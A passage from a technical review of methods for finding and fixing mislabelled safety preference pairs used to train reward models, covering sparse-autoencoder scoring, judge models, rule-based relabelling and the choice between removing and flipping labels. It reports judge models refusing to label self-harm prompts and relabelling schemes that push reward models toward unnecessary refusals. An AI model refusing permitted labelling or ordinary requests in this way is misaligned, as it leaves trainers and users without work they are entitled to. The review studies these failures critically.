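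The best evidence for SAFER is that, in the main results, it beat random removal at all five ratios in both models, by an average of 1.2 points for the 1B model and 1.3 for the 3B model. These averages are fairer estimates than the results at 4%, because one would single out 4% only after seeing the test scores. The ten comparisons aren't independent, since each larger removal includes the pairs in the smaller ones, but chance alone would rarely favour the same method in all ten.

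Several of SAFER's scores do not correspond to a whole number of correct answers, whereas all the random-removal scores do. For example, an accuracy of 96.46% on 740 items would mean 713.8 correct answers. SAFER's scores may be averages over several runs, but Shi and colleagues do not mention averaging.

### How much the settings matter

Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1B model with different settings. The table shows some of the results. Its figure for SAFER at 8% comes from the ablation tables.

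| Version | Safety after removing 4% | Safety after removing 8% |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.20 | 92.86 |
| Autoencoder without fine-tuning on safety text | 90.27 | 93.51 |
| Autoencoder trained on all tokens, not just sentence ends | 93.11 | 92.70 |
| Activations from layer 8 instead of layer 12 | 92.57 | 94.32 |
| 16 safety features instead of 32 | 92.97 | 92.97 |
| 64 safety features | 93.38 | 92.70 |
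| 8,192 features in the autoencoder instead of 16,384 | 93.24 | 94.46 |
| Ranking pairs by GPT-4o-mini's scores | 92.57 | 92.03 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that both the safety fine-tuning and the use of sentence ends are necessary. The results at 4% support this, but at 8% SAFER did worse than the versions without fine-tuning, with an autoencoder half the size, and with an autoencoder that read an earlier layer. With differences this small, the ranking of the versions seems to depend mostly on which ratio one looks at.

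The ablations also suggest that 94.20% was a lucky result. Shi and colleagues tried eleven variations of the layer, number of features, autoencoder size, sparsity and constant C. After removing 4% of the pairs, these versions averaged 92.9%, the same as random removal. Over all five ratios, their 55 results also averaged 92.9%, about half a point, or four test items, above the 92.3% average for both random removal and no removal. The true benefit for the 1B model is probably between this half point and the one-point average advantage of the default settings.

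Reversing labels at the other end of the ranking had a much clearer effect. When Shi and colleagues did this for the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, about 510 pairs, the 1B model's safety accuracy fell to 83.11%, which is 68 fewer correct items. The score therefore does identify pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, but this does not show that the pairs with the lowest scores are mislabelled.

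### Which pairs get low scores

Shi and colleagues did not have people check the removed pairs. The closest thing to a check is the paper's appendix, which prints 12 example pairs with their scores, six of which are negative. The researchers also did not train a policy with the cleaned reward models, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot would become safer.

| Request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Score | Is the label right? |
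|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use someone's personal information without getting caught | Explains how | Advises against it | −2.28 | No |
| "Poison the atmosphere" in a story | Gives writing advice | Refuses | −1.39 | Yes |
| Make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use | Explains how, with a legal caution | Refuses | −3.94 | Probably |
| Say some rude things | Lists fairly mild insults | Swears repeatedly | −7.26 | Yes |
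| Write a story linking offensive traits to a French accent | Declines | Writes it | −1.30 | Yes |
| Manipulate an online vote | Suggests paying voters | Describes other ways | −4.45 | Both are harmful |

Only the pair about personal information is clearly mislabelled, and the pair with the lowest score is labelled correctly. Shi and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate particular features, so they are not a random sample. A pair with a negative score also isn't necessarily in the lowest 4%. A figure caption uses the same term, "score_safe", for a difference in activation strength, so some of these numbers may describe one feature rather than all 32. Still, the table gives little reason to assume that a low score usually means a wrong label.

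The story and cartoon pairs show how filtering with SAFER could teach over-refusal. SAFER counts a refusal feature as safe whatever the user asked for, so a pair that correctly prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal can get a negative score, and many such pairs could be removed. The harmless questions in RewardBench's safety section could reveal over-refusal, but Shi and colleagues report only the section's total. A net gain of 14 items for the 1B model could combine 24 more refusal items right with 10 more harmless questions wrong.

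### How the labels determine what counts as safe

Feature 1472 has the highest contrast score, 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. GPT-4o describes it as responding to text that contains or encourages harm, discrimination or explicit themes. SAFER counts it as a safe feature because its score is positive, and a response gains points for activating it.

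This may be less alarming than it sounds, because a refusal often names the harm it refuses to cause, and the feature could respond to that subject rather than to any endorsement of it. GPT-4o's description could also be wrong. The appendix shows the opposite mismatch for feature 11702, which is listed among the unsafe features although both GPT-4o and the human annotators describe it as active in text about avoiding harm. GPT-4o's relevance rating cannot detect these conflicts, because its rubric gives a 5 to both unsafe content and refusals.

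SAFER takes the direction of each feature entirely from the labels it is supposed to check. This can still work when the errors are scattered or affect only one kind of request. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of the 1,250 fiction requests have flipped labels. Suppose every pair contains a refusal and a harmful answer. A feature equally active in every refusal would appear in 9,000 chosen responses and 1,000 rejected ones. It would count as safe, and the 1,000 flipped pairs would get negative scores. SAFER could then find errors that checks based on neighbouring labels or reward gaps would miss, because it applies what the model learned about refusals from other requests to the fiction requests.

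It could also fail on the same dataset. A feature active only in harmful stories would appear in 1,000 chosen responses and 250 rejected ones, so it too would count as safe. If SAFER used only these two features, and they were equally strong in responses of equal length, they would cancel out and all 1,250 fiction pairs would score zero, whether their labels were right or wrong.

A person could prevent this by reading the descriptions of the 32 features and some of the texts that activate them, then correcting any directions that make no sense. This would take far less time than checking 4,100 pairs. Using labels to assign directions is common practice. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for example, also sorts features into positive and negative by their correlation with human preferences.

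Shi and colleagues tested whether one feature affects the reward by multiplying its activation by five. The feature, number 3389, is associated with refusing and discouraging harm. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 general chat pairs, so the feature influences the reward model's safety judgements. But the model learned those judgements from the same labels, so the experiment can't show whether the labels were right.

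### Filtering generated pairs with a ready-made autoencoder

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used similar features to filter preference pairs written by a language model (the policy). For each question, the policy writes one answer meant to be good and one meant to be bad. If it misunderstands the task, the answer meant to be bad may be the better one, and the pair is then mislabelled.

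SparseRM doesn't require training a full reward model or a new autoencoder. Liu and colleagues took public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and counted how often each feature was active at the last token of chosen and rejected responses. They selected the 128 features that most favoured chosen responses and the 128 that most favoured rejected ones. For each response, they then measured how far the model's activations pointed along each of the 256 feature directions, and trained a small network to turn the 256 numbers into a score. The training loss was

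loss = max(0, γ − (s_chosen − s_rejected))

where the s terms are the network's scores and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should win. Once a pair reaches this margin, its loss is zero. The network trained on 1,000 labelled pairs for each safety dataset. SparseRM then discarded any generated pair whose "good" answer scored lower than its "bad" one, and the policy trained on the remaining pairs with DPO.

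The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the trained policy gave the better response a higher probability than the worse one. The two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU) and a red-teaming dataset (red).

| Filter | 2B, PKU | 2B, red | 9B, PKU | 9B, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 61.8 | 78.1 | 58.9 |
| Standard reward model | 77.9 | 65.2 | 78.7 | 59.3 |
| SparseRM | 79.5 | 67.0 | 79.9 | 60.4 |

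Filtering with SparseRM raised the accuracy of the model with 2 billion parameters by five or six points. With about 1,000 test pairs, each score has a sampling error of 1.3 to 1.6 points, so this gain is probably real. SparseRM's advantage of 1.1 to 1.8 points over a standard reward model is too small to be sure of. Liu and colleagues trained each policy for five rounds and reported the round with the best evaluation accuracy, which tends to make all the scores a little too high. The test measures the probability the policy assigns to existing responses, not whether the responses it writes are safe.

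Selecting features improved accuracy only slightly. SparseRM predicted the PKU-SafeRLHF labels with 94.4% accuracy using 256 selected directions and 93.0% using random ones. A version trained on the model's full activations, with no autoencoder, reached 94.7%. However, when the two versions were used to filter training pairs for the 9B policy, the policy's accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF was 79.9% with SparseRM and 78.7% with the full-activation version. Liu and colleagues argue that the sparse features carry over better from human-labelled pairs to generated ones, but a difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence for this.

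Features had a larger advantage in a related task. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when small changes to a text, such as a paraphrase or an added warning, have reversed a reward model's preference. The classifier worked substantially better with autoencoder features than with the reward model's raw activations, but it detects altered text rather than wrong labels.

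### Reading the features before changing the labels

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) moved the autoencoder outside the reward model and had people examine the features before acting on them. They computed text embeddings of both responses in a pair and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with only 32 features on these differences, with about four features active for each pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality it represents.

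GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. A smaller version of GPT-5 then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's activations. A logistic regression that controls for response length estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred.

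Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets, including LMArena, where members of the public write prompts and compare chatbots' answers.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives advice on committing or hiding wrongdoing | −30 points | 19% |
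| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points | 9% |

Annotators in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF tended to reject harmful answers, while LMArena users tended to vote against refusals. Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They found that one response usually refused a toxic request, the other often supplied unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly preferred the unsafe response.

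They then flipped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs, starting with the strongest. The two LMArena releases contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so the flips affected only a small share of the data. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training with 1,000 flipped labels raised the score to 46.2%. Performance on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

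The gain amounts to about 168 of the 450 safety items, far more than sampling error could explain. But the starting point was exceptionally bad. The original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, and even the corrected model was wrong on more than half the items. The same number of flips would probably help much less on PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators already tend to reject harmful answers.

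This example shows why someone has to judge the direction of a feature. A reward model trained on LMArena learns to score refusals low, so a pair that prefers an unsafe answer would usually have a positive reward gap and look correct. Refusal is more common in rejected responses, so SAFER's contrast score would count it as an unsafe feature, and filtering by that score could remove the few pairs in which users preferred a refusal. Movva and colleagues could see the problem because they read the description and decided that users' dislike of refusals was unsafe.

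LMArena asks users only which response they prefer, so their labels were not mistakes by the dataset's own standard. The flips replace those preferences with a safety standard that Movva and colleagues chose, and some of the replacements are debatable. In one of their strongest examples, the rejected response refuses to write a script about a cartoon character with indigestion. A trainer who wanted to limit refusals to dangerous requests might keep that label.

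The method also has difficulty telling necessary refusals from unnecessary ones, because its embeddings cover the responses but not the prompt. Adding the prompt made little difference on average across the datasets, but on HH-RLHF, including interactions between the prompt and the responses raised the AUC of predictions based on full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. The 32 features also explain the least on HH-RLHF. They captured only 30% of a reward model's improvement over guessing there, compared with 93% on LMArena, so a list of features would miss many of the reasons behind HH-RLHF's labels.

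## Relabelling with judge models and written safety rules

Whether a refusal is right depends on the prompt, so a tool that corrects safety labels has to take the prompt into account. A judge model, a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a person, can do this. A trainer can also change the judge's standard by rewriting its instructions.

### Comparing two responses or classifying each one

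A trainer can show a judge model both responses and ask which is safer, or show it one response at a time and ask whether it is safe. The choice matters most when both responses are harmful. In the earlier pair about manipulating an online vote, one response suggests paying voters and the other describes other ways to cheat. A judge that must pick the safer response will choose one of them, and the reward model will learn to score it above the other. A judge that classifies each response separately should label both unsafe. The trainer can then reject the pair, as Kumar and colleagues did when they built PiKacHHU.

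A trainer can still rank responses from separate verdicts by using probabilities. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and divides the model's probability for "safe" by the sum of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". If the two voting responses scored 0.08 and 0.03, the first would rank higher, but both scores would be too low for either response to be acceptable. The judge-based cleaning that Yeh and Li benchmark considers only which response scores higher, so it cannot reject a pair on the grounds that both responses are harmful.

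Some comparison prompts let judge models declare a tie, but they rarely do. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four open models pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When they scored each response alone from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. On general chat data, rewriting the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they miss small differences, including real ones.

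Newer judge models also rate one response as safer where people see no difference. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of responses to everyday requests in seven languages and called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. Twelve judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose ties far less often. In Yoruba, three of them matched the human safety verdict only 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner. A judge model comparing the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF could likewise label one response as safer in thousands of pairs where both are safe.

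### Classifying the request as well

A check that only labels responses safe or unsafe also loses the pairs that discourage over-refusal. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, counts every refusal as safe. If one response answers a harmless question and the other refuses, both are labelled safe and the pair is dropped.

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, keep such pairs by also classifying the request. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model records the topic of the prompt and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn these answers into a verdict on each response. The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful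 compliance. The method discards pairs with equal verdicts, including the voting pair, where both responses would count as harmful compliance. An unnecessary refusal ranks below a helpful answer, so a pair with one of each stays in the dataset with the right label.

Lyu and Rahmani also found that when the model classified a prompt alongside one response at a time, it described the same prompt differently for the two responses in 291 of 481 pairs. They therefore classified each prompt once, without either response, which reversed 65 of the 465 labels they kept.

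The stored answers also make some errors easy to trace. Six people labelled 200 prompts to check the model's answers. The model had marked 43 of the prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when the people's most common answer was no, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, wrongly marking a prompt as such a request can cause a helpful answer to be labelled "harmful compliance", which would teach over-refusal.

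The same Llama model, used as a direct judge, gave the opposite label on 93 of 443 pairs. Policies trained on the direct judge's labels refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 40.5% for policies trained on the rule-based labels. Both sets of policies refused about 85% of toxic prompts. However, the rule-based method selected the pairs, so the result does not show that rules are better in general.

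### How RuleAdapter labels a pair

Eight rules cannot cover every kind of harm, but checking every pair against a long list of rules takes a lot of computation. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RuleAdapter, which selects five rules for each pair from a pool of 100.

GPT-4 wrote 400 candidate rules, using sources such as the harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the pool contains the 100 that overlapped least. One rule favours the response that "guards user privacy diligently", and another favours the one that best respects intellectual property.

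A rating model, Llama 3 70B, then reads one rule, the prompt and one response, and answers "Yes", "No" or "Irrelevant" to whether the response follows the rule. The score for rule i is

ψᵢ = P(Yes) − P(No)

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. The third option means that the model does not have to guess whether an answer about cybercrime follows a rule about animal welfare. Li and colleagues first tried asking for a number between 0 and 1, but the model nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1.

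The method next looks for the rules on which responses A and B differ most. It ranks each rule by

|ψᵢ(A) − ψᵢ(B)| + γ · sim(x, uᵢ)

Here x is the prompt, uᵢ is the text of the rule, sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and γ controls how much relevance counts. Li and colleagues set γ to 2. RuleAdapter averages each response's scores on the five highest-ranking rules and marks the response with the higher average as chosen.

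In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a handbook on social media for the armed forces. The five selected rules concern privacy, cybersecurity and creativity, and the two responses' ratings on them differ by 0.97, 0.93, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.57. If all five differences favour the first response, its average is 0.80 higher. Although each response is rated separately, the label records which one is better, so RuleAdapter would still label one of the two voting responses as better.

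Scoring two responses on 100 rules takes 200 ratings per pair. To reduce this to ten, Li and colleagues trained a selector, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to predict the best five rules for each pair. They collected about 5,000 prompts, most of them safety-related questions from real conversations, and generated answers with six language models. Llama 3 70B rated the answers on all 100 rules, and they used the formula above to identify the best five for each of 63,000 pairs. The selector was trained on these results to estimate the probability that each rule is among the best five.

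Li and colleagues prove that the rules on which the two replies' scores differ most carry the most information about the true preference. But the proof assumes that a rule becomes more reliable as this difference grows, which can fail when the rule has little to do with the request. In another of their examples, a user asks for a reply in the voice of Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. The selected rules reward politeness, community spirit and suitability for children, so the less sarcastic reply wins.

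### Relabelling HH-RLHF

Li and colleagues drew random samples from HH-RLHF and trained reward models on either RuleAdapter's labels or the original human labels. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, averaged over two runs.

| Pairs | Labels | All safety items | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | RuleAdapter | 93.6 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 91.6 |
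| 1,000 | Human | 92.4 | 76.1 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| 2,000 | RuleAdapter | 93.5 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 90.4 |
| 2,000 | Human | 92.5 | 75.6 | 97.1 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | RuleAdapter | 93.7 | 90.1 | 96.8 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | Human | 91.2 | 72.8 | 96.8 | 94.0 |

At every training set size, RuleAdapter's labels gave the higher total score but lower accuracy on harmless questions. With 5,000 pairs, the relabelled model got about 30 more refusal items right and 11 more harmless questions wrong. Training on more relabelled pairs raised the Do-Not-Answer score but lowered the harmless-question score. This looks more like a shift towards refusal than an improvement in distinguishing harmful questions from harmless ones.

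The comparison is also weak evidence of how many human labels were mistakes, because most HH-RLHF labels record helpfulness and RuleAdapter mainly replaces them with safety judgements.

In a separate test on 1,000 machine-written pairs, RuleAdapter's labels led to a safety score of 95.1%, compared with 93.4% for labels directly from GPT-4. Part of this advantage probably comes from tuning, because Li and colleagues chose five rules and γ = 2 after comparing scores on the same benchmark. Versions with other numbers of rules averaged 93.8%.

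### How often judges match expert labels

Judge models, like the BeaverTails annotators, agree more about whether one response is safe than about which of two is safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), a paper from the AI company Cohere, tested 11 judge models on 2,303 pairs of responses that trained safety annotators had compared. The judges matched the annotators' majority verdict on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, and on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the annotators had a detailed rubric that the judges were not given.

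Agreement is higher for single responses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a judge model agreed with safety experts on 86.7% of 270 responses. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this is the 26 missed violations divided by all 270 responses rather than by the harmful ones. Together with the judge's precision of 94.4%, these figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them.

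How well a judge agrees with humans also depends on the subject. On 100 counselling dialogues in *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge agreed with two domain experts 78% to 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 with human annotators, but its task was easier because it could compare each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer.

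An accuracy of 87% is too low for automatic correction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety labels are wrong and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. The judge would dispute 87 of the wrong labels and 117 of the right ones, so replacing every disputed label would increase the number of wrong labels from 100 to 130.

### Order, length and apologies

Many judge models change their verdict when the two responses swap places. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to choose a winner changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset. Neither result is specific to safety, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that response order could change how often a safety judge preferred one chatbot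 to another by up to 29 percentage points.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the responses is a weak remedy for position bias. The standard judging prompt in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes this instruction, and so did the prompt that Tripathi and colleagues used, yet they had to leave GPT models out of one experiment partly because of strong position bias. It is better to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This prevents order alone from deciding a label, although a trainer may lose many pairs. A good judge reduces that loss; in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 kept 83% to 87% of their verdicts after a swap.

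Length seems to matter less for safety. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant made responses longer without changing their meaning, win rates changed by less than 2.5 points. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, across several qualities, judge models picked the longer response 64.9% of the time and people picked it 60.2% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length or cutting responses to a fixed length. Cutting responses is risky for safety labels, because the harmful part may come at the end.

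Apologies are a bigger problem, and swapping the order of the responses does not fix it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of responses, including harmful ones, and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the version with the apology as safer than the original. They suggest asking the judge narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but did not test this. A trainer could run the same apology test on a few hundred responses before trusting a judge.

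### Errors that judge models share

A judge may have the same blind spots as the model it helps to train. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a conflict of interest when a model family evaluates its own safety. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured responses from their own model family, but the effect averaged only 1.7 points for safety, compared with 5.7 for overall quality.

Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and judges from different families agreed about as much as judges from the same family. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Voting can still cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges partly for this reason, and the panel was much less sensitive than most single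 judges to the order of the responses and to apologies in them, though both still affected its verdicts.

Errors that models share are hard to find if people review only the cases where the models disagree, as in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. In 8.9% of Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict and the human label contradicted it. Some of those human labels may be wrong, since each came from one annotator and a reviewer. Even so, an audit should include a random sample of pairs on which the judges agree. Liang, Ma and colleagues at Amazon search for prompts on which a policy and its reward model both fail, which could show where to concentrate the audit.

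### One written view of harm

Judge models disagree most where the definition of harm is unsettled. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six judges' safety verdicts on the same responses to questions about violence and about regulated matters such as finance. The verdicts were fairly close on violence. On regulated matters, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

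A written policy can settle which response to prefer, but only by imposing one standard, which may not suit every product. For example, RuleAdapter's pool includes a rule favouring responses that avoid financial advice, which would suit a bank's chatbot better than a budgeting app. Written guidance can also change a judge's scores. In *SAVeR²* (2026), adding response guidelines brought a safety grader's scores closer to human ones.

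The practical remedy is to store the policy separately so that a trainer can edit it and relabel the data. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) skips the relabelling. A language model checks each new response against short rules, for example that refusals should not be judgmental, and the results become part of the reward during reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has used the method since GPT-4, partly because changes in safety policy can make old human feedback obsolete.

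In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that can apply different written policies. It ranked responses by severity more accurately than the other models they tested. However, they built most of the test pairs with their own augmentation procedure and do not claim that the result extends to pairs made in a completely different way.

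### Judges that decline to answer

Safety training can stop a judge from labelling the most harmful examples. Lyu and Rahmani's model failed to give usable answers for only 8 of 200 prompts (4%), but all eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm, a failure rate of 36% for that group. For these eight, the model returned refusals or messages of support instead of labels. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports similar refusals, mainly on questions about criminal law.

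When a judge model returns no label, a trainer should record the label as missing, count such cases by type of harm and send them to a person or another model. Filling in a default label could hide the problem. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the analysis treated each one as not matching the expected unsafe answer. If the blanks fell mostly on harmful responses, this would make the tested models look safer than they were.

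Reading the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as RuleAdapter does, always produces a score, even when the model would have written a refusal. The score may be unreliable on text the model would normally decline to discuss, so people need to check these examples as well.

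## Removing, flipping or keeping a flagged pair

All the detectors described so far flag some correct labels along with the wrong ones. A trainer can remove the flagged pairs, flip their labels or keep them. The best choice depends mainly on p, the share of flagged pairs whose labels are truly reversed. Keeping 100 flagged pairs leaves 100p wrong labels, and flipping them leaves 100(1 − p). Removing them leaves no wrong labels, but the model learns nothing from those pairs.

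### When flipping beats removal

Of the 100 pairs that Min and colleagues flagged for length, 47 were mislabelled. If the other 53 had all been correct, flipping the whole group would have left 53 wrong labels instead of 47. If 90 had been mislabelled and the other 10 correct, flipping would have cut the wrong labels from 90 to 10.

Comparing these results with removal requires a value for the lost pairs. Each wrong label cancels a right one, while random variation grows with the square root of the number of pairs. A dataset therefore gives about as clear a signal as

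(right − wrong)² / total

perfectly labelled pairs. The table applies the formula to a dataset of 1,000 pairs in which a detector flags 100 and the other 900 have correct labels.

| Flagged pairs | Value if kept | Value if flipped | Value if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% reversed, the rest correct | 821 | 799 | 900 |
| 90% reversed, the rest correct | 672 | 960 | 900 |
| Neither order is right | 810 | 810 | 900 |

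The last row covers pairs such as two equally harmful answers about rigging a vote. Flipping one of these pairs replaces one arbitrary label with another. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which proposes a corrected loss, points out that earlier noise-resistant methods focus less on such uninformative pairs than on clean and flipped ones. In Min and colleagues' sample, 15 of the 53 pairs that were not mislabelled were ties. Counting them as uninformative raises the value of flipping to 826 and lowers that of keeping to 794, but removal is still best.

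According to the formula, adding a small group of flagged pairs to a clean dataset makes the signal clearer only if more than 75% of their labels are right.

| Share of flagged pairs reversed | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Keep | Remove | Flip |
| 25% to 50% | Remove | Keep | Flip |
| 50% to 75% | Remove | Flip | Keep |
| Over 75% | Flip | Remove | Keep |

If 10% of the unflagged labels are also wrong, flipping becomes the best choice at about 70% instead of 75%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds a related rule into a training loss. A pair with a 50% chance of being reversed gets no weight, and above 50% the loss can push the model towards the opposite order.

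The thresholds assume that errors are scattered. Flipping has an extra advantage when errors are concentrated in one kind of request and outnumber the correct labels there. In the earlier dataset, 1,000 of the 1,250 fiction requests had wrong labels. Even if a detector flagged only wrong labels, it would have to catch more than 750 of them for removal to leave correct labels in the majority. With flipping, it would need to catch only 376, because each flip takes away a wrong label and adds a right one.

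### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

The most direct comparison of removal and flipping is PrefCleanBench, which Yeh and Li presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It covers 13 methods. Ten combine one of five ways of finding suspect pairs with either removal or flipping, and the other three only remove data.

For each method and dataset, they first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it further with DPO. A separate general-purpose reward model scored the trained policy's answers to test prompts. The table shows the average score after removal, then after flipping. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are general datasets. The last row uses instruction-following difficulty, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict a response.

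| Way of finding suspect pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority of six reward models | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
| All six reward models | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
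| Reward gap | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| Gap in instruction-following difficulty | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

Removing flagged pairs scored higher than flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal also scored higher than no cleaning in 13 cases, while flipping did so in only three, one of them by 0.005.

Yeh and Li then tested removal by majority vote with seven other training algorithms and four other base models. Removal raised the average score in 26 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. With the other models, it raised the score in all eight tests on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on the two general datasets. They did not test flipping in these extra experiments, so their evidence against it comes from one model trained with one algorithm.

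### Why removal might win

Yeh and Li argue that flipping repairs only one of the six sources of unreliability, an annotator's mistake, and does not help when both responses are harmful. They also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged prompts were poor, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Flipping the preference between two generic answers to a greeting does not make the pair useful, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

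This explanation fits the calculation, but removing pairs also changes the training in ways unrelated to the labels. Each policy went through its data once, so removing pairs shortened the training, while flipping them did not. Flipping also changed the text the model imitated in the first stage, because the rejected response became the chosen one.

One removal-only method keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, without using the labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which had about 73,000 training pairs, it raised the score from 6.318 to 7.034, slightly more than removing the pairs that GPT-4o disputed. A higher score after removal is therefore weak evidence that the removed labels were wrong. Comparing each method with random removal of the same number of pairs would have helped, but the benchmark has no such control.

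Yeh and Li also argue that several judges are better than one. They read HH-RLHF pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the six models' majority vote, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. They reason that when both responses are harmful, GPT-4o has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time, whereas the six models split their votes and are more likely to remove it.

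The majority rule should instead keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o does. If six models vote at random, the chance that at least four oppose the label is 34%. Correlated votes would bring this closer to 50%, but not above it as long as the models are equally likely to favour either response.

The quality of the judges may matter more than their number. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, ran a similar comparison on HH-RLHF. Removing the pairs disputed by a single reward model, chosen because it was the most accurate of eight on that dataset, gave an average score of 7.22. Removing the pairs that at least five of the eight opposed gave 7.14, and using GPT-4o as the judge gave 6.53.

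### The unanimous vote on PKU-SafeRLHF

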